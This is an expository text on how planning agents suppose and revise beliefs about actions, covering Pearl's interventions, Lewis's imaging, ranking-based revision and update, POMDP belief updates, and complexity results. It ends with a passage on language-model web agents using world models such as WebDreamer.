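The probability of a low battery is 0.4, the same as under imaging, whereas conditioning gave 0.75. Dividing by the robot's habit removes the evidence the habit would otherwise provide.

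Pearl proves that the two always agree, provided imaging meets two conditions. Worlds with the same z must count as equally close, and a world must divide its probability among them by Joyce's rule, in proportion to their credences. Consider any world where X has the value x. It begins with c(x, y, z). The worlds with the same z but another value of X have a total of c(X ≠ x, z) to give away, and this world's share of that is c(y | x, z). It therefore ends up with

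c(x, y, z) + c(y | x, z) × c(X ≠ x, z)

= c(y | x, z) × [c(x, z) + c(X ≠ x, z)]

= c(y | x, z) × c(z)

= c(x, y, z) / c(x | z).

Lewis justified the first condition by weighing miracles against stretches of matching history, while Pearl counts the mechanisms that would have to change. A world with the same past but a different action requires a change only to the mechanism that produces the action, whereas a world with a different past usually requires changes at several points.

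The third line of the proof also has the form of Lewis's formula for causal decision theory, where each setting of z is a dependency hypothesis. As Schwarz notes, some versions of that theory include the causal structure in the hypotheses too, so an agent that is unsure which causal model is right can average over several models.

Like Joyce's rule, the formula fails when the robot is certain that it will not take the lift, because the divisor is then zero. The full equations avoid this problem. If we count the background variables as part of each world, the equations send every world to exactly one world, which has the same background, the new value of X, and whatever follows from the two. This is Lewis's original imaging, with the equations as the selection function. It works for actions of probability zero, and it preserves mixtures for agents who accept the same equations. But it has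 to treat how an untossed coin would have landed as a fact about the world, which Schwarz rejects.

*Causality*, Pearl's main book on the subject, presents this as an advantage over Lewis. In a passage quoted in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), Pearl writes that counterfactuals rest directly on the mechanisms that produce hypothetical worlds, rather than on "an abstract notion of similarity among hypothetical worlds". The advantage is real for a designer, who can test a lift motor and a battery separately but cannot measure similarity. The designer must still judge which actions by people and robots correspond to which interventions. An engineer can get the robot into the lift by ordering it there or by draining its battery, and only the order corresponds to do(lift). If we say that do(lift) stands for the *simplest* action that puts the robot in the lift,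 then, as *What is causal about causal models and representations?* points out, we need a theory of how complex actions are, or else a theory of similarity among worlds.

### When the action leaves a choice open

Suppose the robot can also take the stairs. The question "what if I don't take the lift?" now covers both the ramp and the stairs. An intervention must replace the old equation with one definite value, so do(ramp or stairs) is undefined. Pearl mentions "exercise at least 30 minutes daily" as an ordinary instruction with the same difficulty. Imaging can handle this case because it only needs the closest worlds in which the robot takes one route or the other.

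Pearl asked what assumptions are behind this answer from imaging. His two conditions make imaging on "x₂ or x₃" equivalent to a random policy in which the agent observes z, then does x₂ or x₃ with probabilities in the same ratio as before, c(x₂ | z) to c(x₃ | z).

His example begins with a bad meal. There are three restaurants in town, a taxi driver took you to the first, and you think you should have asked for either of the others. Drivers left to themselves take 80% of their customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. If you know nothing else, imaging gives the second restaurant a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. But there may be two types of driver:

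| | Share of drivers | First | Second | Third | If told to avoid the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the third restaurant | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | always the third |
| Not paid | 0.9 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | always the second |
| All drivers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | second 0.9, third 0.1 |

The overall figures haven't changed, but once z includes the driver's type, imaging gives the second restaurant a probability of 0.9. Suppose a meal is good with probability 0.9 at the second restaurant and 0.2 at the third. The request then gives you a 0.55 chance of a good meal by the first calculation and 0.83 by the one that includes the driver's type. If you ask for the second restaurant instead, your chance is 0.9 whoever drives.

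Pearl tests whether imaging is suitable here by writing out the policy it implies and asking whether whoever carries out the instruction would follow it. He ends with an imaginary dispute. One side says the forecast should be an interval, here from 0.2 to 0.9, unless we know how drivers react to having fewer options. The other side replies that someone with no reason to suspect two types of driver can't do better than 0.5. Pearl doesn't take a side, but he concludes that the extension requires assumptions that one may not be prepared to make.

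The test gives a clear result when the planner will make the remaining choice. A robot that rules out the lift will compare the ramp with the stairs and take the better one. Its past habits are therefore the wrong policy, and it should evaluate do(ramp) and do(stairs) separately. The random policy is more suitable when the planner instructs other agents whose habits it knows.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) give an example where what counts as a cause depends on which alternative worlds we consider. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he can defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, the most widely used one, running away caused the explosion because some code would have stopped it. If we consider only the closest world where Bob stays, the answer depends on what he would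 have entered there. If he did not know the code, he would almost certainly have entered a wrong one, so running away made no difference. Halpern and Pass find the second answer more reasonable, although they think the first may be better if the code has only one digit. For a long code, a system that reviews its own failures should consider the closest world, or it will attribute the failure to not guessing the code.

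There are other ways to extend interventions to "or". Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, take a weighted average over the interventions that would make the disjunction true. The philosopher Rachael Briggs had earlier proposed a stricter rule: "if A or B, then C" is true only if C would follow from A alone, from B alone, and from both together. Halpern and Pass doubt this rule, which can give wrong results. Suppose a robot stayed in its dock with a full battery. We might say "if it had taken the lift or the ramp, it would have taken the ramp". Briggs's rule then implies that if it had taken the lift, it would have taken the ramp.

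### Hindsight and the firing squad

After acting, a planner may want to know what would have happened if it had done something else, given everything it has seen since. Pearl answers such questions in three steps:

1. *Infer* the background: use what happened to revise the probabilities of the background variables.
2. *Intervene*: replace the equation for the action.
3. *Predict*: solve the equations that result.

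His standard example is a firing squad. A court may order an execution, and the captain signals if and only if it does. Rifleman B fires only on the signal. Rifleman A also fires on the signal, but he may be so nervous that he fires without it. Both are accurate, and the prisoner dies if either of them fires. Let the probability of an order be 0.6 and the probability that A is nervous be 0.2, independently of the order. We learn that the prisoner is dead and ask whether he would have lived if A had not fired.

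| Background | Probability at first | Prisoner | Probability given his death | If A had not fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, A nervous | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | dies | 0.12 / 0.68 = 0.18 | dies, because B fires |
| Order, A calm | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | dies | 0.48 / 0.68 = 0.71 | dies, because B fires |
| No order, A nervous | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | dies | 0.08 / 0.68 = 0.12 | lives |
| No order, A calm | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | lives | 0 | lives |

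The prisoner would have lived with probability 0.08 / 0.68, or about 0.12.

The inference step is conditioning, because we have learned that the prisoner died. Intervening and predicting are imaging, since together they move each background's probability to the world with the same background in which A holds his fire. Without the inference step, imaging would put the prisoner's chance of survival at 0.4, the probability that there was no order. But his death is evidence that there was an order, and in that case he would have died even if A had held his fire.

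Conditioning alone is not enough. If we ignore the death and condition on "A did not fire", survival becomes certain, because in this model A not firing means there was no order. If we condition on the death as well, we divide by zero, because the prisoner never dies unless A fires.

When a coin has landed heads and you did not bet, the three steps also correctly imply that you would have won by betting on heads. Step 1 fixes the coin's fall, a background variable, as heads. Step 2 sets your bet to heads, and in step 3 you win. The chances just before the toss could not give this result, because they do not include your observation that the coin landed heads.

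An agent needs to know more to judge what would have happened under a different action than to predict what an action will do. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons, and a light then comes on red or green with equal probability, whichever button it presses. A hidden coin flip before each press may set the same color for both buttons, or it may set opposite colors. If the robot presses the left button and sees red, the right button would have given red in the first case and green in the second. The robot can't find out which case it is in by pressing buttons, however many times it tries, because each button gives red half the time in both.

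Pearl acknowledges that the probability that the outcome would have been different under another action depends on the mechanism behind the data. The robot needs only the probabilities to choose its next press, but it needs the equations to work out whether its last press caused the red light. It may have to open the machine to get them.

### The same operations on ranks

An agent with plain beliefs can use a causal model too. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Rank-based Systems*, proposed a single approach to revision, update and actions, using Spohn's ranks of implausibility. The fuller account is *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996), in which the two authors treat ranks as rough orders of magnitude for probabilities. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, so where the formula for interventions divides, the version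 for ranks subtracts. For every world w in which X = x,

new rank of w = old rank of w − rank(x | parents of X in w),

and all other worlds are excluded. The conditional rank measures how surprising x is, given its causes. It is the rank of the most plausible world with those causes and x, minus the rank of the most plausible world with those causes.

The emergency ranking from the dock illustrates this. The parent of "the robot leaves" is the alarm, which sounds in exactly the worlds where the corridor is blocked.

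| World | Robot | Corridor | Emergency ranking | Technician finds the dock empty | Planner supposes do(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | clear | 0 | excluded | excluded |
| 2 | leaves | clear | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | stays | blocked | 2 | excluded | excluded |
| 4 | leaves | blocked | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The technician subtracts the same number from both remaining worlds, so world 4 is still more plausible and he looks for a fire. For the planner, leaving has a rank of 2 if there is no alarm and 0 if there is one. Subtracting these numbers cancels the surprise of leaving without an alarm, so world 2 becomes more plausible. One ranking now gives the right answer to both questions, which AGM revision could not do with either of its two rankings. The additional information is the direction of the arrow from the alarm to the robot.

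Goldszmidt and Pearl call their formula the ranking equivalent of imaging and report that it conforms to Katsuno and Mendelzon's semantics for update. They also describe it as a kind of conditioning. X gets one more parent, an action variable with the values "do X", "do not-X" and "idle", which overrides X's usual causes unless it is idle. Intervening on X is then the same as conditioning on "do X". The observer who conditioned on forging the general's order was using such a variable. This works because the new variable has no causes within the model, so learning its value reveals nothing about the past. If the planner's beliefs about the battery or the alarm influence what it does, the designer has to leave that influence out when the planner forecasts its actions.

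The formula applies to the agent's general beliefs about how things normally go, before it has observed anything in particular. Once the agent has seen where the book and the magazine are, it also needs to know which of those facts will last until the action is over. Goldszmidt and Pearl add a rule for this that makes a world less plausible whenever a fact in it changes without a cause.

### Where Lewis's logic and causal models disagree

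Even if interventions are a form of imaging, the logic of causal models matches that of Lewis's closest worlds only in part. David Galles and Pearl claimed in 1998 that, for recursive models, the causal framework adds no restrictions to Lewis's. Halpern qualified this claim, finding that recursive causal models correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's structures, and only if we leave out conditionals that begin with "if A or B".

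Members of the subclass obey a principle called reversibility, which Lewis's structures need not obey. In its simplest form, the principle is that if setting A would bring about B, and setting B would bring about A, then B is already true. The book and the magazine on opposite ends of a rope are a counterexample. While the book is up, lowering it would raise the magazine, and raising the magazine would lower the book, yet the magazine is still down. Closest worlds can represent this easily, but a recursive model with one variable for each object cannot, because each variable would have to be a parent of the other. The designer would have to treat the two positions as a single variable.

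Halpern proves that models with feedback can violate Lewis's logic even when they have exactly one solution after every intervention. One example is a loop of three robots that normally all stand still.

- If the first moves, the second moves and the third does not.
- If the second moves, the third moves and the first does not.
- If the third moves, the first moves and the second does not.

Consistent equations can describe this case, but no ordering of worlds by closeness fits them. In the closest world where the first robot moves, the second moves too. In the closest world where the second moves, the first stands still, so this is a different world and must be closer than the one we began with. By the same reasoning, a world where the third moves is closer than that one, and a world where the first moves is closer again. This is a contradiction, because we began with the closest world where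 the first moves. A planner can usually avoid such loops by giving each variable a date, so that a robot's movement at one moment affects the others only at the next.

Even in recursive models, causal and closeness semantics can disagree about counterfactuals with negated antecedents. Suppose a robot stays inside a lift that can be on floor 0, 1 or 2 and is now on floor 0. Halpern and Pass extend causal models so that "if the lift were not on floor 0, C" is true when C would be true with the lift on at least one other floor. It is then true that if the lift were not on floor 0, the robot would be on floor 1, and also true that it would be on floor 2. No ordering by closeness makes both true. Halpern and Pass concede that their extension seems ad hoc. They chose it because it makes their general definition of a cause agree with the usual one in causal models, and a planner has no reason to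 adopt it for forecasts.

For choosing actions, the most important difference between causal models and Lewis's general framework is backtracking. Intervening on a variable in a causal model can change only that variable and its descendants, whereas in Lewis's framework the closest world may have a different past. Halpern and Pass count backtracking as an advantage of Lewis's framework, because people do reason backwards when they look for causes. They show that one can prevent backtracking by also supposing that the background variables keep their actual values.

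### Lewis's conditionals without interventions

Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* that causal reasoning can do without interventions. A possible state in their system consists of a list of which basic sentences are true and a *causal base*, a set of causal rules that those sentences obey. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A small miracle is a minimal change to the causal base. The main theorem is that Halpern's definition of a cause, which refers to interventions, has an exact equivalent that uses only Lewis's conditionals.

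Their example is a video game in which pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing the key, and the system implies only that the character *might* jump if somebody did, not that it *would*. In one of the closest states where the key is pressed, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule no longer holds and the character stands still, so fewer facts change but a rule is lost. Neither state is closer than the other. To conclude that the character *would* jump, one has to suppose both that somebody presses the key and that the key's rule remains in force.

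*Beyond But-for Test* (2026) also compares the two approaches, using argumentation graphs, which record which arguments attack which others and so determine which ones a reasoner may accept. To explain why an argument is accepted, an earlier method by Alfano and colleagues finds the most similar outcome under the same graph in which that argument's status is different. *Beyond But-for Test* objects that some graphs allow only one outcome, so there is no other world to consider, whereas an intervention can change the graph itself. This is a good objection to any closest-world account that keeps the rules fixed, but it does not affect the account by Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, in which possible states can differ in their rules.

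For a planner, that freedom is also the weakness of the proposal. Take the docked robot's three equations as its causal base, and suppose that it leaves. The closest states include these:

- The rule about when the robot leaves has gone, the corridor is clear, and the charging stops.
- All three rules hold, so the alarm is sounding and the corridor is blocked.
- The rules about leaving and charging have both gone, and the robot goes on charging in the corridor.

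The system therefore has no forecast for the corridor or the battery. The planner gets the right forecast if it also supposes that the alarm is silent and that the rules for the corridor and the charging still hold. In a causal model, do(leave) includes these assumptions, because it removes only the equation for leaving and keeps the background unchanged.

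## A litmus test: acting first and observing afterwards

All of these forecasts end when the action does, but an agent carrying out a plan also observes the result, then acts and observes again. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) shows that, although update suits actions and revision suits observations, simply alternating them can fail after one action and one observation. In this approach, the agent updates its beliefs by each action and revises the updated beliefs by each observation.

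The litmus example extends a puzzle from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Robert Moore. A beaker contains either an acid or a base. An agent has a piece of white litmus paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. After dipping the paper, the agent thinks two worlds are possible, one with an acid and red paper and the other with a base and blue paper. It then sees that the paper is red. This is compatible with its beliefs, so every AGM rule removes the world with the base and leaves the other. The agent also concludes that the liquid was an acid before the dip, so alternating the two rules works well here.

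### The paper stays white

Now suppose the paper might be plain, though the agent believes that it is litmus. It dips the paper, and the paper stays white. Alternating update and revision gives the following steps:

1. At the start, the agent thinks two worlds are possible: litmus paper with an acid, and litmus paper with a base. The paper is white in both.
2. Updating by the dip turns the paper red in the first world and blue in the second.
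3. Revising by "the paper is white" contradicts both, so the agent has to move to worlds it had excluded. Dalal's rule chooses those that differ in the fewest basic facts. Changing only the color takes one change, while changing the color and making the paper plain takes two. The agent therefore concludes that it has white litmus paper.

Litmus paper that has just been in an acid or a base can't be white. Not every AGM rule gives this result, but the postulates allow it because none of them refers to the dip. The agent also ends up with the same beliefs it started with. If dipping the paper seemed the best plan then, it will seem so again, and the agent will keep dipping the same piece of plain paper indefinitely.

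Hunter and Delgrande argue that the agent should revise its beliefs about the *start*:

1. Find all the starting worlds from which a dip leads to white paper. These are the worlds where the paper is plain, with either liquid.
2. Revise the original beliefs by this set of worlds. Dalal's rule now keeps both of them, because each is one change away from a world the agent thought possible.
3. Project the revised beliefs forward through the dip, which does nothing to plain paper.

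The agent ends up believing that the paper is plain, with no opinion about the liquid. Both calculations used Dalal's rule, but at different times. In symbols, if A is the action and O the observation, the new belief set is

(K ∗ the starting worlds from which A leads to O) ⋄ A.

Here ⋄ uses a list of what the action does in each world, rather than a sentence describing its effect. After several actions and observations, the agent works out what each observation implies about the initial state, revises its initial beliefs once by all of these implications together, and then applies the actions in order to the result.

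The agent would do no better to *update* on what it sees. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier 1995) describes a variant in which the agent wrongly believes that the liquid is an acid, and the litmus paper turns blue. Update changes each world the agent thinks possible until the litmus paper is blue, so the agent has to believe that something extraordinary happened, such as somebody switching the contents of the beaker. It can't conclude that the liquid was a base all along. It also can't reject the change as impossible, because the KM postulates require a consistent result.

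### Carrying the ranking forward

Hunter and Delgrande prove that, when an observation follows an action, the agent can carry its whole plausibility ranking through the action and get the same result as it would by going back to the start.

| Before the dip | Rank | After the dip |
|---|---|---|
| litmus paper, acid | 0 | litmus paper, acid, red |
| litmus paper, base | 0 | litmus paper, base, blue |
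| plain paper, acid | 1 | plain paper, acid, white |
| plain paper, base | 1 | plain paper, base, white |

Each world keeps its rank when the dip changes it. A world where dipped litmus paper is still white gets no rank, because no starting world leads to it. When the agent sees white paper, the most plausible worlds left are the two with plain paper. The alternating method went wrong because it projected only the worlds at rank 0 and then compared worlds by a measure that didn't account for the dip.

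In 2000 Steven Shapiro and colleagues used the same idea to add beliefs to the *situation calculus*, a logical language for reasoning about actions. A situation is a state of the world together with the history of actions that led to it. As Hunter and Delgrande describe the theory, every initial situation has a plausibility value, and all its successors have the same value. A physical action moves each situation to its successor, and a sensing action eliminates the situations inconsistent with what the agent senses. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations that remain.

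Sensing in this theory satisfies only five of the eight AGM postulates. That would be a defect if sensing were a revision of the agent's present beliefs. Hunter and Delgrande prove that the theory matches their own method for one physical action followed by one sensing action. They conclude that nobody should expect it to satisfy all the postulates, because the right response to an observation depends on what the agent did before.

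In the loop Lang describes for planning under uncertainty, the agent projects the effects of an action and then revises the projected beliefs by the feedback. This is safe if the agent projects its ranking, but not if it projects only its belief set. Update performs only the projection step and, in Lang's analysis, assumes that the agent observes nothing after the start, so that "what you foresee is what you get". Friedman and Halpern also find that update depends on strong assumptions, which may limit its use in AI.

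Lang uses the term *weak reverse update* for tracing an observation back to the worlds that could have led to it. He distinguishes it from *strong reverse update*, which finds the worlds from which the action is *certain* to lead to a given result. Suppose you tell the robot to make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor, and it does so with as few changes as possible. If you later find the book on the floor, either it was there already or neither object was. But if you want the book on the floor, this order is certain to succeed only if the book is there already, because the robot might move the magazine instead. A planner needs the weak form to explain what it sees and the strong form to work backwards from a goal. The two forms give the same result for an action like the dip, which has only one possible result in each world.

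### The same step with probabilities

A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a standard model for planning when the agent can't see the state of the world directly. The agent's belief state b gives a credence b(s) to each state s. The designer supplies two more sets of probabilities:

- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′;
- O(o | s′), the probability of observing o when the state is s′.

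After doing a and observing o, the agent changes its belief state in two steps.

Predict: p(s′) = the sum over all states s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Reweight: b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × p(s′) / (the sum over all states s″ of O(o | s″) × p(s″))

The prediction has the form of general imaging, which divides each world's probability among worlds where the action is performed. The fraction of s's probability that goes to s′ is T(s′ | s, a), and every state that receives probability comes just after the agent has done a. The fractions for each s add up to 1 because the action must lead to some state. They do not depend on the agent's credences, so the prediction preserves mixtures, as imaging does, and works even for an action the agent had been certain it would not take.

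The reweighting is conditioning. After the prediction, the agent's credence in "the state is s′ and I observe o" is O(o | s′) × p(s′), and its credence in o is the sum of these products over all states. Dividing one by the other is the ratio formula:

b′(s′) = c(s′ and o) / c(o) = c(s′ | o).

Suppose a robot needs a base and has a liquid that is an acid with probability 0.7. It pours in alkali, which turns an acid into a base four times in five and leaves a base unchanged. Then it tests the liquid with old litmus paper, which shows the wrong color one time in ten, and the paper turns red.

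| | Before pouring | After pouring | Multiplied by the probability of red | After seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126 | 0.126 / 0.212 = 0.59 |
| Base | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 | 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.086 | 0.086 / 0.212 = 0.41 |

The red paper is also evidence about what the liquid was before the robot poured. It is consistent with three histories: an acid that stayed an acid (0.126), an acid that became a base (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056), and a base all along (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). The liquid started as an acid in the first two, so the probability that it did rises from 0.7 to 0.182 / 0.212, or about 0.86.

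If the robot followed the litmus remedy exactly, it would take 0.86 as its new starting credence and project it through the pouring again. The probability that the liquid is an acid now would then be only 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.17, when the right answer is 0.59. The second projection leaves out the evidence that this pouring failed. Hunter and Delgrande define their method for actions with one possible result in each state, so revising beliefs about the starting state also determines what to believe about the outcome. When an action can turn out in several ways, the agent has to revise its beliefs about both the starting state and the outcome. The two-step calculation does this without storing histories, because it carries every possibility forward with its probability.

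Using probabilities does not solve the original problem if the agent rules out too much. A robot that gives plain paper a credence of zero also gives white paper a credence of zero, so conditioning on seeing white paper would require dividing by zero. Any positive credence in plain paper, however small, avoids this. We saw that giving every *action* a small probability could produce bad forecasts, because conditioning treats an unlikely action as evidence that something is wrong with the agent. That objection does not apply to the color of the paper, because an unexpected color really is evidence that something is wrong with the paper.

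### Planning to look

The robot can also use this calculation before it does anything, to decide whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose that using the liquid gains 10 points if it is a base and loses 20 if it is an acid, while throwing it away scores 0. If the robot pours the alkali and uses the liquid without testing it, the expected utility is

0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 20 = 5.8.

If it tests first, it will throw the liquid away when the paper turns red, because using it would then have an expected utility of about −7.8. It will use the liquid when the paper turns blue. The liquid is a base and the paper blue with probability 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.774, and the liquid is an acid and the paper blue with probability 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.014. The expected utility is

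0.774 × 10 − 0.014 × 20 = 7.46,

so the test is worth up to 1.66 points.

To get this figure, the robot has to suppose that the paper turns red before dipping it. If it used imaging for that supposition and held the liquid fixed, its credence that the liquid is an acid would be 0.14 whichever color it supposed. It would expect to use the liquid in either case, so it would never have a reason to run a test. Lewis assigned conditioning to learning and imaging to supposing, but a planner has to condition when it supposes that it will *learn* something. A single forecast for a plan with several steps therefore uses imaging for what the robot does and conditioning for what it would then see.

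### When a plan fails

So far the agent knew what it had done and nobody else interfered. When a real plan fails, the agent may have been wrong about the start, the action may have misfired, or something may have happened that it didn't see. Boutilier designed *generalized update* to weigh these explanations against each other. It uses ranks of implausibility, like Spohn's, and adds three of them:

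rank of an explanation = rank of the start + rank of the event, given that start + rank of the outcome, given both.

The agent considers every explanation that ends with what it observed, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones.

In one of Boutilier's examples, a warehouse agent has heard a forecast of snow on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. Then a truck arrives on time. Suppose snow has rank 0, a clear road rank 1, and a truck getting through the snow on time rank 3. "There was no snow" has a total rank of 1 and "the truck sped through the snow" has 3, so the agent should give up its belief about the snow and expect the other trucks to be on time too. KM update can't naturally produce this result, because it changes each world the agent thinks possible and doesn't correct the agent's earlier mistakes.

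The same method keeps a robot from repeating a failed plan forever. Suppose the robot has dipped its paper and the paper is still white. The robot gives rank 1 to missing the liquid on any one attempt, rank 2 to the paper being plain, and rank 3 to someone having replaced the liquid with water before the robot began.

| Attempts, all leaving the paper white | Missed every time | Plain paper | Replaced with water |
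|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

After one attempt, the robot believes that it missed, so it should dip again. After two, it can't tell whether it missed twice or has plain paper. After three, it believes that the paper is plain, so it should fetch a new piece. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the robot's arm is bent, that one fault explains all three misses, and the designer should include the bent arm as a starting condition with its own rank.

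The middle term of Boutilier's sum, the rank of an event given the start, is useful only for events that the agent infers. The technician who finds the dock empty should take into account that the robot is more likely to leave during an alarm. But if the robot includes its own habits when it plans to leave, it again forecasts a blocked corridor, the same wrong forecast that the emergency ranking gave. To forecast the consequences of an action it is free to choose, the robot should give the action the same rank in every starting world.

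Boutilier shows that AGM revision and KM update are special cases of generalized update, which also satisfies the KM postulates under certain assumptions. In *A Unified Model of Qualitative Belief Change*, he argues again that ordinary changes of belief involve elements of both revision and update. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) takes a similar approach with probabilities, for settings where events have uncertain outcomes and an agent's sensors may be wrong.

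The methods differ in what they take for granted, and so in what the agent can blame for a surprise.

| Method | What it takes for granted | What the agent can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Update alone | no observations after the start | nothing, since it is never surprised |
| Revising the start and projecting forward | known actions that never fail, with one result in each world | its initial beliefs, or an unreliable observation |
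| Belief in the situation calculus (2000) | known actions and correct sensing | its initial beliefs |
| Generalized update | ranks for starts, events and outcomes | its initial beliefs, an unseen event or an unlikely outcome |
| Predicting and reweighting | probabilities for starts, outcomes and observations | any of these, in proportion to their probabilities |

If no starting world could have led to an observation, Hunter and Delgrande have the agent ignore it. An agent that allowed only for litmus and plain paper would have to ignore an observation that the paper was green. The situation calculus of Shapiro and colleagues can't handle sensing that supports a sentence and then its opposite with no action in between. Shapiro and Maurice Pagnucco extended it in 2004 so that the agent could explain such a conflict by an unseen event. Hunter and Delgrande (2006), in *Belief Change in the Context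 of Fallible Actions and Observations*, had already dropped the assumption that the agent knows what happened. Their agent ranks actions as well as states at every moment, so it can decide whether to distrust its memory of what it did or its sensors. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* develops this into a single measure of plausibility for both.

### What the calculations cost

Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2²⁰ possible worlds, or about a million. A belief set needs one bit for each world, to record whether it is possible. A ranking needs a whole number for each world, and a credence function needs a fraction. Any computer can store these, but actions may need more space. An action with one result in each world needs about a million entries. An action with uncertain results may need a probability for every pair of worlds, or about 1.1 trillion probabilities, and the prediction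 step may have to use all of them.

Designers avoid such tables by describing beliefs and actions with sentences. These descriptions are shorter, but answering a question from them requires a search. Eiter and Gottlob's *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992) analyzes how hard this search is in the worst case for several rules.

In ordinary deduction, a single world where an agent's beliefs are true and X is false shows that X does not follow from those beliefs. Such a world may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. Winslett's update is harder, according to a theorem by Eiter and Gottlob that *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) restates. A counterexample now consists of a starting world and a result where X is false, and one must also check that no smaller change to the starting world would have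 been enough. That check is itself a search, so the program has to run one search inside another.

Dalal's revision is easier than that. It requires finding the smallest number of changes that takes the agent's beliefs to a world where the input is true. With 1,000 facts, a program can test whether 500 changes are enough, then try 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until it finds the number, which takes at most ten searches. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012) takes the same logarithmic limit on the number of searches from Eiter and Gottlob's proof.

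*Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) also covers a revision rule by Ken Satoh, which compares *which* facts change, as Winslett's update does. Answering questions with Satoh's rule is as hard as with Winslett's, so revision is not generally easier to compute than update.

Restricting the language can also reverse which operation is harder. *Horn* formulas are rules such as "if the paper is litmus and the liquid is an acid, the paper turns red", whose conclusion is never of the form "this or that". With only Horn formulas, Winslett's update becomes no harder than ordinary deduction, but Dalal's revision doesn't get any easier, even if every rule also mentions at most two facts.

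It is usually better for a planner to use a description of what an action changes than to search for the closest worlds under a general measure of closeness, because the description is more reliable and takes less computation. Lang reports that answering questions with Doherty and colleagues' procedure, which relies on the facts an effect mentions instead of minimal change, is only as hard as ordinary deduction. He also shows that a designer can describe such actions briefly. Under Winslett's approach, no method can give a short description of every action unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false.

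Longer plans do not necessarily put the problem in a harder complexity class. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, studied questions of the form "if I did this, and then this, and then this, would X be true?". Each supposition requires another revision, but answering the question still takes only one search inside another. Answering becomes much harder if questions can contain negated conditionals, as in "if I did this, would it be false that doing that would lead to X?".

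These results all concern worst cases, and a program may do far better on the problems it meets. They also leave out the memory needed to store past reports. In an example from Hunter and Delgrande, an agent believes that a bird is red. It then receives three reports: the bird is black, it is yellow or black, and it is red or yellow. The second report adds nothing when it arrives, because the agent already believes that the bird is black. But the third contradicts the first. If the agent trusts recent reports more, it drops the first report and concludes from the other two that the bird is yellow. If it had deleted the second report to save space, it would have gone back to believing that the bird is red. An agent must therefore keep its old reports, or a ranking that reflects them.

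A planner that uses probabilities can save memory and time by tracking a sample of worlds instead of all of them. It moves each sampled world according to the probabilities for the action and then gives more weight to those that fit the observation. Sampling can bring back the litmus problem. If the paper is plain with probability 0.001 and the planner draws 1,000 worlds at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them has plain paper. A sheet that stays white would then eliminate the whole sample, so the designer should deliberately include a few worlds with plain paper and give them a correspondingly small weight.

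## Language-model agents that forecast actions before choosing

In the alkali example, the robot's designer supplied the probability that pouring turns an acid into a base. Nobody can write down these probabilities for the web, where a click may lead to any of billions of pages. Agents built on language models instead use a *world model*, a network that takes a description of the present state and a proposed action and describes the next state. The designers don't program in imaging, AGM revision or any other rule for supposing, so we have to work out from the training which rule the forecasts resemble.

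The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes two ways a running agent can use a world model. The model can serve as a simulator that produces possible futures for the agent to choose among, or as a verifier that screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed.

### WebDreamer and a successor

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, is an early simulator for web browsing. An agent on a real website can't try every action and go back, because some actions, such as submitting an order, are irreversible. WebDreamer therefore repeats these steps:

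1. A language model looks at the page and proposes several actions.
2. It drops the proposals that seem irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, the world model writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. The language model GPT-4o scores each predicted result: 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 if it would have gone wrong. WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations of the same action.
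5. The agent performs the action with the highest average and looks at the new page.

The average in step 4 approximates expected utility, because results that appear in more simulations get more weight. A single simulation would be closer to a plain belief, because it describes one result and gives no probability.

Gu and colleagues measured the percentage of tasks each agent completed:

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
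|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tries actions for real and backtracks | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

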